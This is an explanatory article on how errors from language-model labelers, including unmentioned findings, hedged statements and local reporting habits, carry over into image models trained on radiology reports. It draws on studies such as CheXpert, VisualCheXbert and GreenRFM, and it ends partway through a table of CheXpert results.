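# Error propagation when language models extract training labels from expert free-text records

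## How an expert's written record becomes a training label

Radiologists, judges and maintenance engineers record their findings in prose for colleagues to read. Hospitals, courts and companies hold millions of these records. Training a machine-learning model requires a set of structured labels for each case, such as "pneumonia: present". Having experts label old cases by hand is slow and expensive, so developers now often use a large language model to read each record and output the labels. A system that does this is called a labeler, and a label that no expert has checked is called a silver label. Developers then train another model, called the downstream model, on the silver labels.

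Labelers make mistakes, and a model learns from wrong labels just as it does from right ones. Some mistakes average out over thousands of examples, but others cause errors in the trained model. Radiology offers the most evidence on which mistakes average out and which don't, partly because its public datasets are so large. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with training labels that a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

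### One report, step by step

Here is an invented chest X-ray report:

> The heart is not enlarged. Patchy opacity at the left base, possibly pneumonia. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax.

The developer first chooses a list of labels. Suppose it has five entries: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and fracture. The opacity, the one abnormality the radiologist definitely saw, is not on the list, so it gets no label. For CheXpert, a radiologist read 1,000 reports to see what could be extracted, and the team chose 14 labels based on frequency and clinical relevance. They kept pneumonia even though it is a clinical diagnosis and not strictly something an X-ray shows. Their labeler read only the "Impression", the part of a report that sums up the key findings, so it would miss a rib fracture mentioned only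 in the body of the report.

Next comes the prompt, the written instruction that goes to the language model along with the report. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. Their prompt allows "true" only for a finding that the report confirms without a hedge, meaning wording that expresses doubt, such as "possibly" or "cannot be ruled out". Hedged findings become "uncertain". Everything else is "false", and that includes unmentioned findings, which the report neither affirms nor denies. The prompt in *GreenRFM* (2026), written for 30 findings on CT scans, draws the line elsewhere: 0 is only for findings that the report explicitly rules out, while −1 covers both ambiguity and missing information.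 In *More performant and scalable* (2025) the labeler had to answer 1 or 0 for each of 18 conditions, with nothing in between. The older CheXpert labeler had four outputs, one of them a blank for unmentioned findings. On the invented report, these rules would give:

| Finding | Four outputs, with a blank | Three outputs, unmentioned is false | Three outputs, unmentioned is −1 | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
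| Cardiomegaly | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | uncertain | uncertain | −1 | 0 or 1 |
| Pleural effusion | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Fracture | blank | false | −1 | 0 |

Labels can differ even when no labeler has misread a report, because they also depend on the rule for findings the report doesn't mention. In a real dataset, that rule decides most of the labels. A rule-based labeler found no mention of pneumonia in 88% of 190,460 CheXpert reports, of cardiomegaly in 80%, and of fracture in 95% (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020, *CheXbert*).

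The answer also has to be machine-readable. Kreutzer's team had GPT-4o fill in a template in JSON, a text format that keeps each finding's name next to its value. The *GreenRFM* prompt requires a single line of 30 numbers in a fixed order, so skipping one would assign every later value to the wrong finding. A fixed format can also lead the model to fill in a value that the report doesn't support. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, extracted 14 fields from each of 2,923 CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. In their best workflow, the most common remaining error was a definite value for a field that two radiologists had found impossible to determine from the text.

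Most image classifiers train on two values, so the developer has to convert "uncertain" to one of them. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one model with every uncertain label set to "true" and another with every one set to "false". Either rule treats all "possibly pneumonia" cases the same way, so it will be wrong for some of them. Blanks need converting too. CheXpert's training labels count them as negatives, so a report that doesn't mention a fracture is labeled "no fracture".

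A script then pairs the labels with the images. Files can get mixed up at this step, and labels can also end up on the wrong images because a report covers a whole examination. The CheXpert image model takes one view at a time, so a front view can be labeled "pleural effusion: present" when only the side view shows the fluid. The radiologist may also have known things that are not in the image, or have been wrong about it.

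In training, the network outputs a probability *p* for each finding, and a loss function measures how far *p* is from the label *y*, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent. Irvin and colleagues used the standard one, cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the patient in the example has no pneumonia and the network correctly gives it a probability of 0.1. With the right label, the loss is 0.11. If the conversion rule has turned "possibly" into "present", the loss is 2.30, about 22 times as large, and training pushes the network away from its correct answer. Silver labels can also do damage when the cutoff for "present" is chosen. Kreutzer and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set whose labels nobody had checked either.

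The last step is testing, which needs a reference standard, meaning the labels that count as correct. Kreutzer and colleagues had a medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, check the test labels against the reports and correct them, using follow-up images to settle the uncertain ones. Irvin and colleagues labeled from the images instead, taking the majority vote of five radiologists on 500 examinations. They also warned against ChestX-ray14, then the usual benchmark for chest X-ray models, because its test labels came from an automatic labeler, whose mistakes would therefore count as correct answers.

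The student's corrections showed that GPT-4o had got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, and only 71% to 86% of reports had every label right, depending on the hospital and the body part. If errors were independent, 98.8% accuracy on the 26 labels of a collarbone report would leave about 73% of reports without errors. The actual figure at the team's own hospital was 78.5%, so the errors cluster somewhat in difficult reports.

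### Measures of accuracy

A percentage of correct labels can flatter a labeler badly when the finding is rare, and the literature therefore uses several other measures. All of them start from a table of counts. Suppose a labeler has read 1,000 reports, and the reference standard has pneumothorax present in 100 of them:

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler: present | 80 | 40 | 120 |
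| Labeler: absent | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the labeler marked "present" (80 of 100, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it did not mark "present" (860 of 900, or 0.96). Precision is the share of its "present" labels that were correct (80 of 120, or 0.67). Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases in which the finding is truly present. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 10 true cases in 1,000 reports, the labeler would correctly mark 8 reports "present" and wrongly mark about 44, for a precision of 0.15.

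F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which here is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 40 + 20), or 0.73. It ignores the 860 easy negatives, which accuracy includes. Accuracy is 94%, but a labeler that always answered "absent" would get 90%. The rule-based program that Fink and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 98.5% but an F1 of 0.81.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The labeler and the reference agree on 94% of reports. If they assigned "present" independently at random, at their actual rates of 12% and 10%, they would agree on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. People who build reference standards report kappa for pairs of experts, since experts also disagree.

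AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits models that output a probability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The labeler in the table outputs only yes or no, so cases with the same answer tie, and its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, 0.88.

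F1 values from different papers may not be comparable. Smit and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.798 for their labeler and 0.743 for the CheXpert rules on a set of 687 reports. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) reported 0.905 and 0.886 for the same two labelers, using a radiologist-labeled set of the same size from the same collection and describing the averaging in much the same words.

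### Same text or different input

How a label error carries over depends a great deal on what the downstream model takes as its input.

In the same-text case, the downstream model reads the same records as the labeler. Training a small model can be useful even when a labeler already exists, because the small model can be much faster. Smit and colleagues' labeler processed 190,460 reports in about 18 minutes on one graphics processor, while the CheXpert rules had taken 36 hours on an ordinary processor. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a large language model to label chest X-ray reports for 76 kinds of abnormality, cleaned up the output, and trained a small text model on the result.

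A model trained on a labeler's output can learn to repeat the labeler's errors when its input contains the wording that caused them. In a study by Smit and colleagues, the CheXpert rules did not label "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, and neither did a text model trained only on the output of those rules. On held-out reports, the model matched the rule-made labels with an F1 of 0.977. Against radiologists' labels from another hospital it scored 0.755, close to the rules' own 0.743. The change of hospital explains some unknown part of that drop, and the model corrected a few of the rules' mistakes, but it had mostly learned to reproduce their labels.

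In the different-input case, the downstream model gets only an image or a signal, not the text. Kreutzer and colleagues' networks, for example, worked from X-ray pixels alone. If a labeler mislabels records because of a misspelling, the affected images have nothing else in common, so an image model has no pattern to learn from the errors. But wording is sometimes related to what the image shows. Radiologists write "mildly enlarged" about hearts that are mildly enlarged, so a labeler that consistently misreads that phrase will mark many borderline hearts as normal, and an image model can learn to make the same error.

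Published results for image models are encouraging but inconclusive. In *More performant and scalable*, an image model trained on language-model labels performed comparably to models trained on labels from more expensive annotation. Kreutzer and colleagues' elbow models averaged an AUC of 0.80, but the team trained no comparison model on human labels and acknowledges that the effect of labeling mistakes is therefore unknown.

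### From word rules to prompts

Automatic labeling of medical records is much older than language models. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, whose first version marked a finding as absent if it came up to six words after a negating word. *Evaluation of negation phrases in narrative clinical reports* (2001), by the same group, reported 78% sensitivity and 84% precision for it on sentences from discharge summaries. A six-word window is too short for a phrase like "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where "effusion" is the eighth word after "clear".

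*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the word window with grammatical rules that follow the links between words in a parsed sentence, however far apart they are. On one public set of reports, a program that only spotted the names of findings had a precision of 13.8%. Adding a later version of NegEx raised it to 77.2%, and NegBio raised it to 89.8%. NegBio supplied the labels for ChestX-ray14, but those labels were later found to be significantly less accurate than first reported, according to the overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. The CheXpert labeler of 2019 kept the grammatical approach and added phrase lists that radiologists compiled by hand and more rules for detecting uncertainty.

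The next labelers were built on BERT, a language model small enough to retrain for a single task. Smit and colleagues trained one called CheXbert, first on the output of the CheXpert rules and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. Its F1 score was 0.798, close to the 0.805 they measured when they scored one radiologist's labels against another's.

CheXbert has a separate output for each of its 14 findings, so adding a fifteenth would require new labeled reports and another round of training. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from methods that needed a custom-trained model for each use to large language models, which need only the reports and a prompt. A hospital can then add a finding by adding a line to the prompt.

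The other reason is money. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (2026), Fink and colleagues calculated that radiologists needed 32.8 hours and €1,229.50 to label their 2,923 embolism reports. Language models needed an average of 12.4 hours and €2.60, not counting setup. The 22 models, some of them very small, got every field right in 85.1% of reports on average, compared with 95.0% for the radiologists. The best two, GPT-4.1-mini and the freely downloadable Falcon3-10b, had an F1 of 0.98 on individual fields, compared with 0.92 for the radiologists and 0.81 for the rules.

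Those figures come from reports that radiologists filled in on a template, which are easier to extract labels from than free prose. Fink and colleagues also built their reference standard from the report text, so an F1 of 0.98 means that the labels closely matched what the radiologists wrote. Nobody in the study rechecked the scans to see whether the clot was there.

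## When the record differs from what was true

A developer can check a silver label against what the expert wrote or against what was true, and the two checks can give opposite results. Suppose a doctor in intensive care orders a chest X-ray to see whether a breathing tube is in the right place. The patient's heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly), as it has been all week, and the radiologist writes only about the tube. A labeler that leaves cardiomegaly blank is correct about the report. But if the developer then converts blanks to negatives, the image enters the training data with cardiomegaly labeled "absent". A better labeler would not prevent this error, because the report doesn't mention the heart.

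The success rates of the two steps multiply. If radiologists mention 60% of enlarged hearts and a labeler catches 95% of the mentions, 57% of enlarged hearts end up with the right label. A flawless labeler would raise that to 60%.

It is also hard to establish what was true. Researchers usually substitute the judgment of a panel of radiologists who look at the image again, but the radiologists don't always agree. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) looked at the votes of three readers who had relabeled part of ChestX-ray14. The three disagreed on airspace opacity, a whitish area in the lung, in 10% of the images.

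### Comparing reports with images

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, published an early check of this kind in 2019, covering about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and from MURA, a set of arm and shoulder X-rays. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the precision of the labels was 10% to 30% lower than reported in the dataset's documentation. According to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*, most of the cases labeled emphysema, a lung disease, actually showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), a radiologist scored labels twice, accepting 65% to 68% of those from ChestX-ray14 and 77% to 81% of those from CheXpert.

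The emphysema error probably came from the labeler, which matched a word without using its context. Other errors may have come from the reports. Comparing labels with images counts both kinds of error without distinguishing them.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) left out the automatic labeler and compared radiologists' labels of reports with radiologists' labels of the corresponding images. They used the CheXpert test set, whose images a panel of five radiologists had labeled without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. Another radiologist had read the Impression section of each report, without the images, and marked each of 14 conditions positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Jain and colleagues counted blanks as negative and calculated the results twice, once with every uncertain label counted as right and once with every one counted as wrong.

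Average kappa across the eight conditions with at least 50 positive images was between 0.31 and 0.43. Kappa was highest for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, at 0.74. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it), the two sets of labels agreed about as often as expected by chance.

The automatic labeler caused little of the disagreement between the report labels and the image labels. Against the image labels, the rule-based CheXpert labeler had an average F1 of 0.54, and the radiologist who read the same reports had one between 0.47 and 0.56, so having an expert read every report would hardly have improved the labels.

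The direction of the errors depended on the finding. These counts treat every uncertain label as right, so they are the most favorable ones for the reports:

| Condition | Positive on image | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report | Sensitivity of report label | Precision of report label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 33% | 77% |
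| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 5 | 12% | 86% |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 67% | 51% |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 89% | 59% |

The instructions caused some of this. The person reading the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report that mentioned cardiomegaly got a blank for its parent category, enlarged cardiomediastinum. Jain and colleagues suspect that this rule explains the 223 missing positives in the parent category, but it can explain at most 65 of them, because the reader found cardiomegaly in no more than 65 reports.

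For cardiomegaly, the main cause seems to be omission. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and radiologists don't keep describing a large heart unless something important changes. In other cases, the radiologist described the heart in the Findings section but not in the Impression, the only part the reader saw. Whether a heart looks enlarged also depends on the patient's position.

For pleural effusion, the reports had too many positives. The reporting radiologists could look at earlier films and would write "decreased" or "trace residual" about fluid too faint for the panel to call from a single image. Radiologists also differ in how much fluid they need to see before they call it an effusion. A few disagreements were mistakes, including one where the reporting radiologist had overlooked an effusion.

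Some of the 65 extra effusions may well be real, since a radiologist who can compare two films may notice fluid that the panel missed. These labels can still be poor for training, because an image model given only the later film may have no visible sign of the fluid to learn from.

Jain and colleagues also tried a repair, training a text model, VisualCheXbert, to predict from the report what a radiologist would see on the image. Expert image labels for hundreds of thousands of X-rays would have cost too much, so they used the output of an image model as the training target. They then fitted a final adjustment to the test set's expert labels, each time leaving out the study they were scoring. Average F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Nearly half of the gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the instructions had caused part of the problem. The average gain over the other seven conditions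 was about 0.08, with essentially none for effusion and edema.

The repair works because what radiologists write helps predict what they left out. For example, when a report mentions atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), the image is less likely to show support devices. Jain and colleagues think this is because radiologists rarely bother to mention atelectasis in intensive care, where most patients with such devices are. But a label based on such an association is a guess, and it will be wrong for patients who don't fit the pattern.

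Labels that agree better with image readers may not produce a better model. Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, averaged labels that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 had extracted from knee MRI reports with an image model's predictions for the scans. On 58 studies that experts had labeled from the images, the averaged labels had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.892 for the report labels alone. A network trained on the averaged labels then scored 0.872 on a hidden test set, while the same network trained on the report labels scored 0.877. A difference that small could be chance, but the averaged labels did not visibly improve the network.

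### Unmentioned findings

Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the scan, so they leave out findings that have no bearing on the doctor's question, along with much that is normal. They also abbreviate. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" and doesn't list the enlarged heart that usually goes with it.

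How much reports leave out depends on the finding. *GreenRFM* includes label counts for 29,377 chest CT scans from a hospital in Anhui, China. The labeler found a clear yes or no on pleural effusion in almost 99% of the reports. It found no clear answer on cardiomegaly in 78% of them, or on hiatal hernia in 92%.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, measured how often an unmentioned finding was actually present. Two radiologists reread CheXpert images, and a finding counted as present if either judged it definite or probable.

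| Finding | Present on the image but unmentioned | Unmentioned but present on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The two columns divide the same cases by different totals. If a developer treats unmentioned cardiomegaly as absent, 93% of the resulting labels are right, but 44% of the enlarged hearts are labeled as not enlarged. The numbers are small, and counting a finding when only one reader saw it raises the omission rates, but the results are in the same direction as those of Jain and colleagues.

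In the simplest case, the effect on a trained model is easy to work out. Suppose radiologists mention a finding that is present with the same probability *c*, whatever the image looks like, and never mention it as present when it is absent. Then for any image *x*:

P(mentioned | *x*) = *c* × P(present | *x*)

A model trained on the mentions learns the left-hand side. With *c* = 0.56, a heart that has an 80% chance of being enlarged gets a score of 0.45, so it would be classified as normal at a cutoff of 0.5. The ranking of the images doesn't change, so the AUC can stay high while the model misses patients with enlarged hearts. This is consistent with a comparison in *GreenRFM*, where turning uncertain and unmentioned findings into negatives lowered an image model's AUC only from 0.858 to 0.844.

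Kobayashi and colleagues deliberately caused the loss of sensitivity by randomly removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the true mentions from the training data of models that write reports from X-rays. The more they removed, the fewer findings an ordinary model detected. A version whose loss function accounted for the true prevalence kept its sensitivity at 0.76 to 0.77.

That correction depends on *c* being the same for every image, which isn't always true of real reports. Images whose reports omitted an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) differed measurably from images whose reports mentioned one, and the correction recovered no more of the omitted cases than ordinary training did. Kobayashi and colleagues found no such difference for effusion and atelectasis.

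Whether an omission implies absence also depends on the finding. In Kooklan's 58 knee studies, 41 reports did not mention synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining, and the experts saw it in 14 of those knees. Thirty reports did not mention a Baker's cyst, a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee, and the experts saw a cyst in only one of those knees. Labeling unmentioned findings as absent is therefore reasonable for Baker's cysts but not for synovitis.

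Besides omitting findings, reports can contradict what experts see. The experts saw fluid in 35 of the 58 knees, but for 13 of these the report stated that there was none. Kooklan's main explanation is that the radiologists who wrote the reports apparently wanted to see more fluid than the experts did before they called it an effusion.

Developers can count an unmentioned finding as a weaker negative instead of counting it fully or discarding it. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a CT model with a loss function that gave explicit denials a weight of 1 and unmentioned findings a weight of 0.3. They dropped an unmentioned finding if the report affirmed something with nearly the same name, because radiologists have several words for the same thing. This compromise is sensible, but a single weight for all findings can't reflect a difference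 like the one between synovitis and Baker's cysts.

How unmentioned findings are treated also affects test results. On abdominal CT scans, Durugöl and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.923 when they excluded unmentioned findings and 0.889 when they counted them as negatives. Some of the drop may come from findings that were present but not mentioned, so that correct predictions were counted as errors. The added negatives may also have been harder to classify than the ones radiologists explicitly ruled out.

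### Adding findings that a diagnosis implies

Rabaey and colleagues tried to fill the gaps from the reports themselves. They started with 1,473 chest X-ray reports that already had 14,049 findings in structured form. For 14 common diagnoses, a radiologist and an AI researcher drew up pathways, charts of the signs that normally accompany a diagnosis, which another radiologist and an oncologist then revised. The experts included a sign if they agreed that it appears in more than 80% of cases. The charts are linked, so congestive heart failure leads to pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), edema leads to consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and consolidation leads to opacity.

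A program then applies the pathways. When a report affirms one of the 14 diagnoses, the program adds the signs below it on the chart. It adds nothing for a diagnosis that the radiologist ruled out, since "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity". Each added sign gets the same certainty as the diagnosis, which Rabaey and colleagues estimate from the radiologist's wording. If heart failure has a probability of 0.6, the enlarged heart also gets 0.6. If an added sign contradicts the original report, the program keeps what the report states. The program added 4,761 findings, an increase of 33.9%.

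These additions describe a typical patient, and nobody checked them against the images. A patient with heart failure and a normal-sized heart would become a training example of cardiomegaly unless the radiologist commented on the heart's size.

The 80% threshold offers less protection than it seems to. It is the experts' estimate, not a measured frequency. It also applies to everyone with the diagnosis, but the program adds the sign only for patients whose radiologist did not mention it. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have the sign and radiologists mention it in half of those 80, leaving 40 unmentioned. If radiologists never comment when the sign is missing, the other 20 patients are unmentioned too, and the program is right in 40 of 60 cases, or 67%. If they note its absence in 18 of those 20, it is right in 40 of 42, or 95%. Rabaey and colleagues have no data on which case is closer to real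 practice. The probability can fall further over a chain of additions. Two steps at 80% each may leave only 64%, yet the program gives the last sign the same certainty as the diagnosis it started from.

Rabaey and colleagues report that additions clashed with findings already in the data in only about 0.9% of cases. This is weak evidence that the additions are right, because when a radiologist didn't mention a sign, there is no finding for the addition to clash with. They acknowledge that even strong associations have exceptions and that child nodes of the same diagnosis should not all have the same probability, and they recommend checking against the images.

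The pathways would also not help in the case of the intensive care patient with the breathing tube. The radiologist recorded no diagnosis that implies an enlarged heart, so the program would have had nothing to expand. Only 29 findings in the whole dataset triggered the heart failure pathway. The method is better suited to making a radiologist's reasoning explicit than to recovering findings the radiologist left out as irrelevant.

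### Local practice and measured heart size

Radiologists may see the same finding but disagree about whether it is worth reporting. *GreenRFM* describes a test with CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans. Chinese radiologists reread 554 scans labeled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. Under their own reporting practice, they considered only 188 (33.9%) to show a reportable hernia.

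The other 366 labels aren't necessarily wrong, because many of those patients may have a small hernia that radiologists at one hospital record and those at another ignore. The test included no scans with a negative label and no second reading under the original hospital's practice, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between readers. Still, a model that learned "hiatal hernia" from CT-RATE would flag many scans that these radiologists see no point in flagging.

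Cohen and colleagues had found the same problem with chest X-rays when they trained models on one public dataset and tested them on others. Predictions of cardiomegaly, edema and effusion carried over best. For "infiltration", a vague term for abnormal material in the lung, a model trained on one dataset and tested on another tended to score images without the label higher than images with it. They concluded that the meaning of the labels changed from hospital to hospital more than the images did. They doubted that better automatic labelers would solve this, partly because radiologists differ about what is relevant enough to include in a report.

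Researchers disagree about whether to respond by retraining models on local reports. *GreenRFM* recommends retraining on each hospital's own reports, which raised the average AUC on abdominal CT scans at the Anhui hospital from 0.705 to 0.821. Cohen and colleagues advise against local retraining because the model is probably just picking up local biases. The higher AUC can't settle this, since the test labels came from the same hospital's reports. A hospital has reason to retrain if it wants a model to flag what its own radiologists would flag, but it needs labels from another source if it wants to find what they overlook.

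A measurement can replace a second opinion on heart size. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues used a program to outline the heart and lungs on 246,904 chest X-rays. They divided the width of the heart by the width of the chest and counted a ratio above 0.55 as cardiomegaly. They then compared the results with labels that the CheXpert rules and Llama 3.1 8b, a small language model, had extracted from the reports.

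| | CheXpert rules | Llama 3.1 8b |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio, labeled cardiomegaly | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| High ratio, not labeled cardiomegaly | 13% | 10% |
| Normal ratio, labeled cardiomegaly | 1.4% | about 3.3% |

The CheXpert rules labeled about 24% of the hearts above the cutoff as enlarged, and Llama labeled about 43%. The rules therefore failed partly because they misread reports, a problem that a language model could fix. But Llama also labeled more hearts with a normal ratio as enlarged than the rules did, so its overall agreement with the measurement was only about 87% (calculated from the other percentages that Li and colleagues give), compared with 85% for the rules.

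The ratio is also an imperfect measure of whether the heart is enlarged. It grows when a patient doesn't breathe in fully, and a radiologist can allow for that. Many radiologists use a cutoff of 0.50, so they could reasonably call a heart with a ratio of 0.52 enlarged. The 10% of X-rays on which Llama found no cardiomegaly despite a high ratio thus include some where the radiologist judged the heart normal or didn't mention it, and others where Llama misread the report or the program drew the outline badly. Li and colleagues did not reread the reports or the images to count each kind.

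## Hedged statements and the labels they become

Radiologists often mention a finding without committing to whether it is present. In the reports Rabaey and colleagues used, radiologists hedged 2,066 findings (15%) with phrases such as "likely" or "cannot be excluded". They hedged 49% of their statements about pneumonia but only 1% of those about pneumothorax.

For a finding like pneumonia, most of the positive labels can depend on how developers treat hedged statements. The CheXpert training set has 4,576 "present" labels for pneumonia and 15,658 "uncertain" ones. A developer who converts "uncertain" to "present" gets 20,234 positive examples, more than four times as many as a developer who converts it to "absent".

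### What a hedge can express

Some hedges express a probability. Radiologists write "likely pneumonia" when they think the patient probably has pneumonia and "pneumonia less likely" when they think the patient probably doesn't.

Other hedges express a choice between diagnoses. The most common hedge in Rabaey and colleagues' data was "or", with 373 uses, ahead of "likely" with 239. A radiologist who writes "atelectasis versus consolidation" is sure that part of the lung looks abnormal but can't tell whether it has collapsed or filled with fluid. The two labels therefore depend on each other. If exactly one diagnosis is right, marking both "present" produces one error, and so does marking both "absent".

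A hedge can also describe a limit of the examination. "Difficult to assess" may just mean that the patient moved or didn't breathe in fully. Rabaey and colleagues dropped this phrase from their list because it reflected the limits of the image more than doubt about the finding.

Radiologists may hedge some statements out of legal caution. Kreutzer and colleagues found fewer hedges in their German reports than they expected from earlier studies. They suggest that radiologists hedge more in countries where malpractice suits are common, such as the United States, though the study did not test this. If they are right, "cannot be excluded" may mean very little when a radiologist writes it about every patient.

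The wording of a hedged statement often doesn't show why the radiologist hedged. A radiologist might write "pneumonia cannot be excluded" because of a suspicious shadow, a blurred image, or habit.

Labelers can also output "uncertain" when the radiologist had no doubt. The CheXpert rules label "heart size is stable" as uncertain because a reader who hasn't seen the previous report can't tell whether the heart is enlarged. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) puts such statements in a new category, "stable", so that developers can handle them separately from real doubt.

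Labelers also miss hedges. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, point out that rule-based labelers detect doubt only when it has an explicit marker such as "possibly", and often miss doubt that a radiologist expresses in other ways, such as doubt about the cause of a finding. Even for explicit hedges, the CheXpert rules had an average F1 of only 0.77, compared with 0.90 for negations and 0.95 for detecting that a report mentions a finding.

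### Rules for converting uncertain labels

The simplest rules relabel every "uncertain" as "absent" or every one as "present". Manzo and Ive also tried randomly relabeling half of the uncertain labels as "absent" and half as "present".

A developer can instead leave the uncertain finding out of the loss and still train the network on the image's other findings. Self-training starts the same way, but the developer then uses the trained network to predict a probability for each uncertain case and trains again with those predictions as labels.

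Another option is to make "uncertain" a third class, so the network learns to predict when a radiologist would hedge. The label can also be a probability, such as 0.2, because the cross-entropy formula works for any *y* between 0 and 1.

Suppose that 1,000 reports contain the phrase "pneumonia cannot be excluded", and that 200 of these patients have pneumonia. The rules then produce these errors:

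| Rule | Pneumonia labeled "absent" | No pneumonia labeled "present" | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All absent | 200 | 0 | |
| All present | 0 | 800 | |
| Random half and half | about 100 | about 400 | |
| Drop the case | 0 | 0 | Loses 1,000 labels, 200 of them for real pneumonias |
| Third class | 0 | 0 | The network learns when radiologists hedge, not who is ill |
| Target of 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Every label is off by 0.2 or 0.8, but the average is right |

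Self-training is missing from the table because its errors depend on how good the first network is.

Of the rules that give a yes-or-no label, "all absent" makes the fewest errors, but it isn't necessarily the best, since the errors may not be equally harmful. If missing a pneumonia does more than four times the harm of a false alarm, 800 false alarms are better than 200 missed cases.

Dropping uncertain cases creates no wrong labels, but it removes the images that radiologists found hardest. It can also remove a lot of data. For consolidation, CheXpert has almost twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones.

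The case for a target of 0.2 comes from the loss function. Suppose that the network can't tell the 1,000 images apart and gives all of them the same probability *p*. A fifth of the patients have pneumonia, so the network's average loss against the truth is

average loss = −[0.2 log *p* + 0.8 log(1 − *p*)]

The slope of this curve is −0.2/*p* + 0.8/(1 − *p*). It is zero when 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2. The curve rises on both sides of that point, so the average loss is lowest there, at 0.50. The average loss is 0.93 for a network that has learned from "absent" labels to answer 0.01, and 3.69 for one that has learned from "present" labels to answer 0.99.

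Putting *y* = 0.2 into the cross-entropy formula gives the same expression. Training this network on a target of 0.2 therefore moves it toward the same output as training it on 1,000 correct expert labels would.

The argument is weaker for real images, because they differ. Suppose that 500 of the images show a faint shadow and 180 of those patients have pneumonia, while the other 500 look clearer and only 20 of those patients have it. The correct outputs are 0.36 for the images with a shadow and 0.04 for the clearer ones. Expert labels would teach the network this difference. A target of 0.2 for every image pulls the predictions for both groups toward 0.2, and labeling every image 0 or every image 1 doesn't separate the groups either. Under any of these rules, the network has to use other reports, in which the radiologist was definite, to learn what distinguishes the 200 patients with pneumonia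 from the 800 without it.

### The CheXpert comparison

In 2019, Irvin and colleagues trained networks under five of these rules and tested them on 200 chest X-ray studies, using the majority vote of three radiologists as the reference standard. They reported the AUC for five findings:

| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
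| Dropped | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

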